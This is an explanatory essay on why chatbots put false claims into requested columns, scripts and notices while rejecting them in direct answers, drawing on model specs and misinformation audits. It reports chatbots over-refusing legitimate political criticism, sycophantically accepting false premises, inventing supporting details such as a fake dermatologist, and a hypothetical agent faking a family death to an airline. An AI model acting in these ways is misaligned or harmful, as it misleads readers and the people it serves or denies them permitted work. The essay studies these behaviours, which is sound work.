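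Other evidence comes from inside the model. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that prompting a model to play historical figures changed what it asserted but had little effect on an internal measure of what it treats as true. Such measures need careful interpretation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a similar measure reversed during role-play but changed much less after a story that was plainly fiction. Von Klinski and colleagues showed that many lie detectors partly track whether a model is obeying instructions. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report that when a lie is about what the model knows, detectors built from honest and deceptive roles mostly respond to the reply's wording.

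The Assistant Axis offers a test that doesn't depend on measuring truth. Researchers could record a model's position on the axis while it proofreads the notice, writes the column and plays the barber, then repeat all three tasks while holding the model near the Assistant end. If the model makes false claims because it is simulating a character, the barber should make fewer of them or the model should correct them, while the proofread notice should hardly change. If none of the three texts changes, the character account would have failed the test.

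## The view that writing a one-sided text on request is legitimate

Explaining why a chatbot leaves the correction out of the Pellworth column doesn't settle whether the omission is wrong. Defenders of compliance argue that it often isn't, because people have good reasons to want one-sided text and the user who requests and signs it is its author.

### Who needs one-sided text

Speechwriters write for ministers whose policies they oppose. A novelist needs a crank to sound convincing for the scene to work. A student assigned one side of a school debate can't practise with an essay that gives both sides equal space, and satire often presents nonsense as if it were serious. Adding a correction to any of these texts could spoil it.

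The argument is strongest for people with unpopular opinions. The council has a press officer, while a resident who dislikes the council's lamps may write poorly or in a second language. A chatbot can put his complaint into a form that a newspaper will print. If it helped only with opinions it judged sound, it would mostly help people who are already heard.

The user also has more control over the finished text than the chatbot does. He decides what to argue, can change any sentence and answers to his neighbours for the result. An editor can then turn the column down, and the council can reply to it. But the comparison with a human speechwriter has limits, because a speechwriter knows her client, risks her own reputation and can ask where a figure came from before she uses it. A chatbot writes for strangers and usually gets no information about what happens to the draft.

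### The free-expression case against refusals

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has studied what chatbots refuse to write. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023), its researchers compared chatbot makers' rules on hate speech, misinformation and disinformation with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds, and Article 20(2) prohibits certain kinds of incitement to hatred. The researchers acknowledged that these articles do not directly apply to private companies, but used them as a benchmark and concluded that the companies' rules fell short.

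The researchers also tried out the chatbots and reported that most refused more than 40% of the prompts, in a passage that the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted. The chatbots were generally willing to argue one side of a controversy but not the other. The researchers described this evidence as anecdotal, and those chatbots are now long out of date. The think tank reported in *That Violates My Policies* (2025) that some models had become more open by April 2025.

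Two of its researchers made the broader argument in an op-ed that the Hawaii Tribune-Herald published in April 2024. They argued that chatbot users typically encounter little hate speech or misinformation unless they ask for it, whereas people on social media have much less control over what they see. They therefore thought that stricter controls might be justified where content reaches the public, rather than where someone drafts it. This argument works well for a debate student, whose essay may never leave the classroom, but less well for the notice on the Pellworth lamp post, because the neighbours who read it did not ask for it and no platform could check it before they saw it.

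In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, studied how models respond to requests for political criticism. PBS reported in July 2026 that Claude agreed to make a pamphlet criticizing Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to make one criticizing Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The Oversight Board warned that such refusals can suppress speech in every product built on a model, and that users may not know it is happening. It also suggested that the refusals may reflect particular governments' efforts to stifle criticism.

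These findings show that refusing to write one-sided text does harm, which can fall most heavily on people who criticise repressive governments. They do not show that a chatbot should include false claims when it agrees to write, since even an entirely hostile pamphlet against a king can be accurate.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, introduced in May 2024. When the company announced a major revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it promised users "intellectual freedom to explore, debate, and create" without arbitrary restrictions.

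The *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the rules at the top, which mainly concern serious harm and breaking the law. Below them come further instructions from OpenAI, then those of developers who build products on its models, and then those of users. At the bottom are guidelines that a user can override implicitly. For example, a user who asks a model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Models should do what users ask unless a higher-ranking instruction conflicts with the request or it falls into a category that calls for refusal or a partial, safe answer. Someone who wants a column against street lamps therefore doesn't have to justify the request.

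OpenAI also lists red lines for all uses of its models, one of which rules out "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" and the erosion of participation in civic processes. A single column in the Pellworth paper does not easily fit that description, but a thousand letters to the council under invented names would fit much better, even if each made only the column's claims.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had organised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, honesty and minimising harm. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the red lines were unchanged and the ranking of instructions was fundamentally the same.

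The new version drops most of OpenAI's detailed style advice but keeps a firmer expectation that models approach questions objectively. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should report what both supporters and critics think, and OpenAI marks a slanted answer as bad.

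Two of the Pellworth requests differ under this rule. Someone who asks for a column against the lamps has explicitly chosen a side, but someone who says he is a concerned citizen and asks what his neighbours should know about the lamps has not, even if the model can guess his opinion. A stated identity alone should therefore not make the answer one-sided, let alone false.

An OpenAI update on 18 August 2026 also clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. These would include the hair loss and the uncounted bats.

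OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, but they do not always follow it. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Both are older models, but according to CNA, the company acknowledged in October 2026 that its current ones did not yet fully reflect the new version of the Spec either. Readers therefore can't tell from a false column by ChatGPT alone whether OpenAI permits such text or has failed to prevent it.

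### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, published on 21 January 2026, which it uses to train Claude. Thezvi notes that OpenAI mostly sets rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic wants Claude to hold "high standards of honesty" and to use careful judgement when weighing possible harms. In its announcement, it lists honesty among its ethical aims for Claude, ahead of being helpful.

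These standards do not make one-sided writing dishonest. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) apply the honesty rules to Claude's sincere assertions, so arguing a side, writing a persuasive text or playing a role set up by the user does not count as lying. They also want Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold. Anthropic calls such statements "performative assertions". *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, gives playing devil's advocate or another character as examples.

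The two companies allow the Pellworth column for different reasons. For OpenAI, objectivity is a default that users can override by explicitly asking for a perspective. For Anthropic, the column isn't a statement of Claude's own views, so the rules on honesty don't forbid it. The difference matters most when a request is unclear. If a resident wrote only that his campaign needs something for Friday's paper, OpenAI's model would have to decide whether he had explicitly asked for a partisan text, while Claude would have to decide whether he understood that the text did not express Claude's own view.

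### Two standards for one claim

A sincere assertion invites the listener to rely on it. If a chatbot tells a resident that the lamps cause hair loss and he acts on that, it has misled him. A performed assertion doesn't invite this reliance, as long as both sides know it is a performance. When a student asks for the anti-lamp side of a debate, nobody believes that the chatbot is giving its considered opinion.

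Direct questions and op-eds therefore fall under different standards. The rule of honesty applies to direct questions and leaves almost no room for a false answer, even a harmless one. For an op-ed, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to weigh the potential harm against the value of creative expression and political freedom. They ask it to consider how likely and how severe the harm is, whether it can be undone, how many people it would affect and how directly Claude would contribute to it.

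By that standard, the claim about the lamps does little damage. Some neighbours may worry about their hair, and the council may waste money replacing good lamps. A chatbot could reasonably write the column and still refuse one that told parents a safe medicine would poison their children.

The standard depends on who presents the claim as true, and to whom:

| Text | Who presents the claim as true | Standard |
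|---|---|---|
| Answer to a direct question | The chatbot, to the user | Honesty |
| The barber's lines in a comedy | Nobody | Weighing of harms, with little to weigh |
| Column containing the user's false claim | The user, to readers | Weighing of harms |
| Column containing a false claim that the chatbot added | The user, to readers, perhaps after the chatbot has misled him | Both |
| Message that the chatbot sends on the user's behalf | The chatbot, to the recipient | Honesty |

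The argument from authorship is weaker when the chatbot adds claims of its own. Suppose the resident supplies the rumour and the chatbot adds an invented dermatologist who has confirmed it. The resident can take responsibility for his own claim, but he may reasonably assume that the dermatologist exists. NewsGuard's analysts saw ChatGPT make such additions in 2023. The user did not knowingly author them, and calling them performance doesn't justify them if he can't tell which parts the chatbot made up.

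The worried resident poses a similar problem. He believes the rumour and may take a fluent notice as confirmation from a well-informed source, even if the chatbot is treating it only as a piece of writing. If he doesn't recognise the notice as a performance, it is no longer clearly one, so the rule of honesty gives the chatbot a reason to tell him that the claim is false, whether or not it writes the notice.

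The two standards may explain why chatbots handle direct questions more strictly. They cannot explain how this gap arose, because ChatGPT already showed it in January 2023, before OpenAI or Anthropic had published these documents. The written rules may justify, and perhaps reinforce, a pattern that training had already produced. If models do follow the two standards, they should comply less often as the likely harm of a requested column rises, while their answers to direct questions should stay accurate however dangerous the claim. They should also write the same false paragraph more readily for a novel than for a newspaper. A model that wrote all of these texts equally readily would probably not be taking harm into account.

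### Choosing the side and choosing the facts

Suppose a resident tells the chatbot that he made up the hair-loss story and wants a column presenting it as true in Friday's paper. Few people would call the request legitimate, even though he is still the author and still wants to argue one side.

Critics of compliance accept one-sided arguments but object to invented facts. Lawyers work under a similar rule. A defence lawyer may argue for a client she privately doubts and leave the prosecution to make its own case, but she may not knowingly present false evidence. The resident can fully express his opinion that the lamps should go without the invented story, and including it prevents readers from judging his argument properly.

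One of OpenAI's new examples, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, supports this line. A user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family, and has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. The rule of honesty applies directly because the model itself is talking to the airline, whereas in the column the resident is the speaker. But the column misleads the newspaper's readers just as the lie would mislead the airline, so a rule that treats the two cases very differently depends heavily on who signs the text.

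The example is also easy, since hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should fake a bereavement to save $150. Thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Opinion texts are difficult because users who make up a story seldom say so.

Defenders of compliance reply that a chatbot usually can't know how someone will use a text. The request for an anti-lamp column could come from the debate student, someone writing a parody of the local paper or a teacher preparing a lesson on rumours. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine all the people who might plausibly send a given message and look for the response that would be best across the whole group. If most of those people are harmless, refusing all of them to stop one liar isn't justified, even apart from the measured harms of over-refusal.

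A chatbot also cannot always establish the facts. Its training data ends at some date and probably contains little about Pellworth. It cannot check whether the bats have left the church tower, while the resident may have watched them go. Many true complaints are unsubstantiated at first because the first people to notice a problem rarely have proof. A chatbot that wrote only what it could confirm would be least useful to them, and it would give its developer considerable influence over which complaints sound credible. The Oversight Board's findings make this a practical concern, since the developer may not know that it is favouring some governments over others.

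This reply is convincing against blanket refusal and against treating every unconfirmed claim as false. It applies to the claim about bats but not to the one about hair loss, which the chatbot calls false whenever someone asks directly. Doubt about the facts therefore can't justify leaving that claim uncorrected.

Not knowing how a text will be used is also a better reason to write it than to leave its false claims uncorrected. A debate student loses nothing if the chatbot notes below the draft that the hair-loss claim is false, and the worried resident may decide to leave the claim out. Similarly, under OpenAI's new guidance on angry emails, the model may mention that the user could regret sending one, but the user decides whether to send it.

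A private note wouldn't stop the resident who invented the story, because he already knows it is false. The chatbot can avoid helping him mislead his neighbours only by refusing or by writing the column without the claim. He has also told the chatbot exactly what he plans to do, so ignorance of how the column will be used is no excuse in his case.

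## The view that tests overstate the problem

Sceptics accept that someone can get a chatbot to write that the Pellworth lamps cause hair loss. They doubt that chatbots spread falsehoods as often as the best-known failure rates suggest, because those rates come from small sets of prompts, some of which testers wrote to provoke failures. They can also point to several tests from 2025 and 2026 in which chatbots rejected most false claims, even when the question was worded as if the claim were true.

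### Leading questions about American elections

The sceptics' best evidence comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation and extremism. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about voting in ten US states: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. For each state, they wrote 15 questions that ordinary voters might ask and five leading questions about false or disputed claims, on subjects such as voting by noncitizens and the security of drop boxes. They asked every question in English and Spanish with web search switched on, collected the answers in June 2026 and published the study in September. The leading questions produced 300 responses in each language.

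The models refuted the claim in 91% of the English responses and 89% of the Spanish ones. They affirmed it in only 4 of 300 English responses and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Most of the remaining English answers were ambiguous and came from two models. Muse Spark took no clear position in 22% of its English answers and Gemini in 18%, while no other model exceeded 4%. An AI model classified the responses, and analysts who checked a 5% sample put its accuracy at 92% to 100%. Classification errors of a few per cent could easily change the count of four English affirmations, though they would hardly change the 91% refutation rate.

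The chatbots did worse on the ordinary questions. In English, 71% of their answers were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because a chatbot can refute a rumour in one sentence but may need several to explain how to register to vote.

About a dozen of the 50 leading questions in English are close to direct questions, such as whether a voting machine can flip someone's vote in Minnesota. A chatbot that answers no rejects a rumour without having to contradict the user.

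Only one of the six models, Grok, refuted a question about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues asked two such questions and do not say which one this result is for. One was why the state still allows voting by mail, and it mentioned a real case from 2018. The other was how many more elections harvesting could have influenced without anyone knowing. Neither rests on a plain falsehood that a chatbot could deny, so both are more like the claim about Pellworth's uncounted bats than the one about hair loss. De la Fuente and colleagues think models do better on specific claims about past elections because journalists have already debunked them, while vaguer worries are harder to debunk.

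The researchers call their results an "encouraging best-case scenario". They asked each question once without following up, whereas a real user might keep arguing until the model changed its answer. They reached five of the models through developers' interfaces, which may lack the instructions and safeguards of the consumer apps. They also chose well-known controversies, and warn that the results may not hold for new or very local claims.

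One of their findings counts against the sceptics. Utah asks people who vote by mail to give four digits from an identification document, but in 2026 a ballot without them can still count if the signature matches. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. They also asked three broader questions about voting by mail, and only 9 of those 36 responses mentioned the digits. Only 4 of the 9 explained the signature check, and the other five could lead a voter to think that a ballot without the digits won't count. Leaving out an exception is less serious than writing a false column, but the pattern is similar, because a model may give a fact when someone asks for it and omit it when the subject comes up in passing.

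*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes a more controlled example. The researchers trained models on false information about capital cities, and later trained one of the models on the truth. That model then answered the direct question correctly, but still scored near chance in a guessing game that relied on the same facts. Testers who only asked it to name the capital would have concluded that the problem was fixed.

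### Foreign propaganda

NPR's August 2026 test also favours the sceptics, although NewsGuard, whose audits they criticise most, helped design it. Two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR put them to six chatbots and four search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%.

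Search engines did worse, failing in 18 of 120 searches (15%). NPR counted a search as a failure only if the relevant links on the first page contained only false information. The AI summaries above some search engines' links failed more often than the links did. Google's were mostly right, but Bing's failed on most of the questions where they appeared. Comparing chatbots with search engines matters because many people who don't ask a chatbot will use a search engine instead. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that a teacher would be ecstatic if three-quarters of students got such questions right by searching.

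Google still objected to the test. A spokesperson said that many of the answers NPR had marked as failures contained useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, a larger study of four models, found fewer outright failures. It covers 2,268 responses to 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of responses and repeated it in 3%. The other 16% would have left a user unable to tell whether the fabrication was true.

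An earlier study challenged a NewsGuard audit. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of their answers. It argued that Russia was "grooming" the models by filling the web with falsehoods for them to absorb. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested this explanation on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard's report, three about widely debunked claims, and five that closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites. They ran each prompt on each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 responses.

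Only 21 responses, or 5%, supported the false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 responses, or 8%, but only four of those responses used the sites to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda story as one of several conflicting reports, which is at best a weak correction. The researchers call their study preliminary, and developers have since replaced all four models.

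In all these tests, researchers asked chatbots questions rather than having them write a column or a notice, or speak as a barber. The results are good evidence that chatbots now handle most leading questions about well-known falsehoods, but they don't show what happens when a user asks for a text containing the falsehood. To dismiss that problem as well, sceptics have to argue that such requests are rare or that audits measure them badly.

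### How audits arrive at their failure rates

NewsGuard's regular audit puts 30 prompts to each chatbot, three for each of ten false claims. If a chatbot fails on 30% of them, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.16

so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 46%. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the 30 answers as independent, and a chatbot that is wrong about a claim once is likely to be wrong about it again. Combining ten chatbots gives 300 answers, but they still concern only ten claims. A month with unusually difficult claims could raise the average even if no chatbot had got worse.

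The mix of prompts also matters. An overall failure rate is an average of the rates for different kinds of prompt, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall rate = Σ (share of prompts × failure rate)

NewsGuard gives neutral, leading and malign prompts equal weight. In an invented example, a chatbot that fails on 5% of neutral prompts, 25% of leading ones and 60% of malign ones would have an overall failure rate of 30%. If 90% of real requests were neutral, 9% leading and 1% malign, the rate would be about 7%. Outsiders don't know the real shares. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would help to show whether the tests overstate the problem. Even if the average rate were low, the harm could be serious, because one person can distribute many copies of a single false notice.

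Critics also object that NewsGuard counts non-answers as failures. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that in an August 2026 audit, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. The difference arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects Beijing considers sensitive. A reader who sees only the 53% could easily think the Chinese chatbots had repeated propaganda in more than half of their answers.

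Whether non-answers count as failures can reverse a trend. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which reproduces a NewsGuard report, the share of responses containing false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of non-answers fell from 31% to zero, partly because chatbots had begun to search the web for current events. If non-answers count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. If they are excluded, the share of answers containing false claims rose from 26% to 35%, so the chatbots had become less accurate when they answered.

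Other tests give very different failure rates too, depending on whether an unclear answer or a refusal counts.

| Test | Every response that does not refute the claim counts as a failure | Only a response that repeats the claim or leaves it unchallenged counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues, leading questions in English | 9% | 1% |
| NPR's test, reported by Abu-Fadel | About 25% | 7% |
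| *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* | 19% | 3% |
| NewsGuard's August 2024 audit, from beSpacific | 49% | 18% |
| NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, from beSpacific | 35% | 35% |

The stricter count suits someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is a useful source of news. NewsGuard defends it by arguing that a chatbot that avoids difficult subjects is an incomplete product. The narrower count is better for measuring whether chatbots write misinformation, since a chatbot that declines to answer hasn't spread a falsehood.

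### Gaps in reliable sources

Alyukov and colleagues also argue that NewsGuard mistook a shortage of good sources, which they call a data void, for manipulation. If hardly anyone except a propaganda site has written about a subject, a chatbot that searches the web will find the propaganda site. Almost all the Pravda citations in their test came from narrow prompts, with 14 from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the researchers' own prompts based on obscure Pravda stories. If Russia had successfully groomed the models, the researchers would have expected citations across all kinds of prompt, including those about widely debunked claims.

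Other studies also suggest that chatbots depend on what others have published. In *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, the models rejected 93% of fabrications that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, but only 76% of the others. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, researchers gave models summaries of relevant fact-checks. The best setup scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries.

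But data voids and manipulation can occur together. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, reports that state-backed propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, and someone could do this to target topics where reliable reporting is thin. NewsGuard says that one Russian operation published 6.3 million articles in 2025 to spread 207 false claims. Alyukov and colleagues accept that propagandists can create or exploit data voids, but doubt that the Pravda network does so deliberately. Its sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They argue that the network would concentrate on obscure topics if it were aiming at gaps.

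The cause of a false answer matters little to the user who gets it, but it matters more for explaining why a chatbot writes claims that it calls false when asked. A chatbot that repeats a falsehood because it found no better source may not know the claim is false. Audits that don't also ask the chatbot directly about each claim it got wrong may count many such cases. Sceptics can reasonably say that these failures are no evidence of how chatbots handle role-play or opinion columns.

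The same dependence on published sources weakens the sceptics' own evidence, because chatbots may do much worse on errors that nobody has debunked. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with multiple-choice questions about the latest BBC news (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Four chatbots answered between 88% and 96% of the questions correctly when the premises were accurate. The researchers then made a detail in each question false, for example by crediting a figure to the wrong organisation. Accuracy fell, ranging from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

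The fall in accuracy exaggerates how often the chatbots missed a false premise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 78% of the false premises but chose the right option only 46% of the time, so it often detected the error and still answered wrongly. Suzgun and colleagues used only 100 altered questions per chatbot, all in English, and say that the results don't directly measure everyday behaviour. Newer models may also do better. But Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the four at detecting false premises, still missed 20% of them, and ordinary users probably make small mistakes about yesterday's news more often than they ask about Russian propaganda.

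### NewsGuard's reply and its commercial interest

NewsGuard defends its leading and malign prompts by pointing to real users with agendas, whom its analysts have observed. Some ask chatbots leading questions and cite the answers to make false claims look credible, while foreign actors use AI to produce propaganda in bulk. This is a good reason to test such prompts, but not to average their results with those from neutral ones. How chatbots respond to malign requests matters to a Pellworth councillor worried about a campaign of fake letters, but a resident who only wants to know whether the lamps are safe needs the figure for neutral questions.

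NewsGuard also offers an explanation for other researchers' lower rates. It tests claims in the month they are spreading, and by the time someone repeats the test, chatbots can find articles that debunk them. Developers may also have updated their models, and answers can vary with the user's location and subscription. The difference between 93% and 76% for claims with and without fact-checks makes this explanation plausible. Testing so early also means that NewsGuard's rates describe chatbots at their weakest, when a rumour is new and reliable sources have not yet covered it.

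Alyukov and colleagues' complaint about transparency is harder to answer. They say NewsGuard's report on the Pravda network did not include the full set of prompts or the rules for classifying answers, and did not properly separate chatbots that repeated a claim from chatbots that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard now publishes its general scoring categories and offers researchers examples and new false claims on request. Researchers can use these to run similar tests, but they cannot check how NewsGuard's analysts scored the original answers.

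NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results. It sells custom testing to AI companies and licenses its database of false claims to them, and it says its testing reduces failures by two-thirds or more. When it announced an earlier confidential audit service, it said developers could afterwards license its data to train their models. In June 2026, it launched a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which uses only sources that NewsGuard rates as reliable. Stelter, in *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem*, reported for CNN that the chatbot would cost $6 a month after a free introductory period. Gordon Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, told him that other models' susceptibility to foreign disinformation was one reason the company "saw an opening in the market".

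High failure rates help to sell all of these products. This doesn't make the rates false, and NewsGuard's researchers also wrote the questions for NPR's test, in which chatbots did fairly well. But the company has little financial reason to adopt gentler prompts or a narrower definition of failure. NewsGuard advertises its own chatbot by saying that the leading models spread false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time, without explaining there that two-thirds of the prompts in its standard audit are leading or malign. A potential subscriber would probably assume the figure describes ordinary questions.

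## Whether accurate answers to questions carry over to requests for text

A test of whether accuracy carries over has to give the chatbot the same claim both as a question and as a request for a column, and report the results separately. The four views lead to different expectations. If safety training makes the chatbot react to wording, accuracy should carry over only to requests that look like the training examples. If the chatbot is doing the task the user gave it, accuracy should suffer in almost any text that needs the false claim. If it weighs harms as its developer intends, it should write the Pellworth column but refuse the one about a safe medicine. Sceptics expect much of the gap between answers and requested text to disappear once testers exclude claims that the chatbot also gets wrong in answers and prompts that hardly anyone sends.

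### The same ten claims as questions and as texts

On 28 April 2026, NewsGuard published a comparison of this kind, *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026). Its analysts tested the free version of Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, with ten false claims about the war in Iran that had spread online in March. Outlets or networks aligned with Russia, China or Iran had started or passed on all ten. The analysts put each claim to Le Chat as a neutral question, a leading question and a malign prompt. The malign prompts asked for something to share, such as a breaking news story or a social media caption. The analysts ran all 30 prompts in both English and French.

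| Prompt | False answers in English | 95% interval | False answers in French | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Leading question | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| Malign prompt | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |

Because the claims are the same in each row, the totals give a minimum for how often accuracy failed to carry over. In English, Le Chat repeated one claim in answer to a neutral question and eight in response to malign prompts. At least seven of those eight must be among the nine claims it did not repeat when asked neutrally, so accuracy failed to carry over for at least 78% of the nine. In French, the minimum was eight of nine, or 89%. Some of the neutral answers that did not repeat a claim may have been evasive rather than correct, since the published figures count false answers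 and not debunks.

This share is a better measure of the gap than an overall failure rate, which also includes errors made because a chatbot lacked the correct information. Le Chat's one false answer to a neutral question in English seems to be such an error. The chatbot confirmed a story about a government aircraft and cited a fake news site registered the day before the story appeared there.

Le Chat had already lost most of its accuracy on leading questions, which do not ask it to play a role or write a text. It failed on six of them in English and seven in French, only two fewer than on the malign prompts in each language. Its main weakness therefore seems to be that it accepts the user's assumptions, which sycophancy or training with too few false premises would explain better than role-play. Web search may make this worse, because a search that starts from the false claim is more likely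 to find pages that repeat it. In reply to one leading question, Le Chat cited a site in the pro-Kremlin Pravda network.

Some malign prompts also try to get around safeguards, so the last row of the table may overstate how often ordinary writing requests fail. But in the example Blachez describes, the analysts simply asked for a breaking news story about the downing of a fighter jet, and Le Chat wrote a convincing one.

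### How much ten claims can show

The simple margin of error used for NewsGuard's 30-prompt audits breaks down with so few answers. For one failure in ten, it gives a range from −9% to 29%, and a failure rate can't be negative. The intervals in the table come from a formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson, which works better for small samples:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

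Here p is the observed failure rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.1 and n = 10, the middle of the interval is 0.21 and the margin is 0.19, which gives about 2% to 40%. With p = 0.8, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so Le Chat's true failure rate on malign prompts about claims like these could be anywhere from just under half to nearly total.

A more informative test compares Le Chat's responses to the neutral question and the malign prompt for each of the ten claims. If the type of request made no difference, a claim that Le Chat repeated in only one of the two cases would be equally likely to have been repeated in either. In English, there were either seven such claims, all repeated in response to the malign prompt, or nine, of which eight were. By chance, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur 1.6% of the time for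 the first possibility and 3.9% for the second. For French, the figures are 0.8% and 2.1%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference between neutral questions and malign prompts.

The audit is good evidence that Le Chat did worse on malign prompts than on neutral questions, but the smaller differences in between are less certain. The five extra failures on leading questions in English would come up by chance about 6% of the time, and the two further failures on malign prompts at least half the time. The audit therefore can't show whether asking for a text causes more failures than asking a question that assumes the claim is true.

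The French results don't double the evidence either, since they concern the same claims. Le Chat may also be weaker than most of its competitors. Euronews (2026) reported that in another test, published in June, all four Mistral models scored below 40% at detecting Kremlin talking points. But in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Mistral was in the middle of the field. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it repeated false claims in 37% of responses, compared with 10% for Claude and 57% for Inflection's chatbot.

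### Voice assistants and Claude

*Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) separates questions from writing requests more clearly. It tested three voice assistants on 20 false claims, five each on health, American politics, world news and foreign disinformation. One of its three prompt styles, malign, asked for a script that narrated the claim as if it were true, which the assistant then read aloud. Across all three styles, ChatGPT Voice repeated false claims in 13 of 60 responses and Gemini Live in 14 of 60.

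Most of the failures came from requests for scripts. ChatGPT failed on 10 of 20 script requests (50%) and Gemini on 9 of 20 (45%). NewsGuard's article also gives these two percentages the other way round, but the combined count is the same either way, at 19 false scripts from 40 requests (48%). The other 8 of the two assistants' 27 failures came from the 80 questions, a rate of 10%.

Half of those 80 questions were leading. Even if all eight failures came from leading questions, the failure rate for these would be only 20%, far below Le Chat's 60% or 70%. ChatGPT and Gemini usually rejected false premises in questions, yet they wrote the false script almost half the time. For these two chatbots, the request for a text itself made a large difference, as the task-following explanation predicts.

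The results also varied by subject. ChatGPT declined all five health scripts and Gemini declined four, so at most one of ten health scripts repeated the falsehood, compared with at least 18 of the 30 on other subjects. When the analysts asked for a radio segment against a vaccine, ChatGPT debunked the claim instead. The chatbots could behave this way because they weigh harms, or because their safety training happened to include many requests about vaccines. Task-following alone can't explain the difference, because writing a script is the same kind of task whether the subject is a vaccine or a drug cartel.

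Amazon's Alexa+ repeated no false claims in 60 responses, and often explained why the claim was wrong. An Amazon vice president credited safeguards and partnerships with news organisations, including the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers. Good sources can help an assistant recognise a false claim, but ChatGPT and Gemini wrote scripts containing many claims that they had evidently recognised as false. Amazon must therefore have done something else too, perhaps making Alexa+ less likely to write such scripts. Blachez and colleagues didn't test whether Alexa+ would write a one-sided script based on true claims, so it might also refuse legitimate requests. With only 20 script requests, its true failure rate on them could be as high as 16%.

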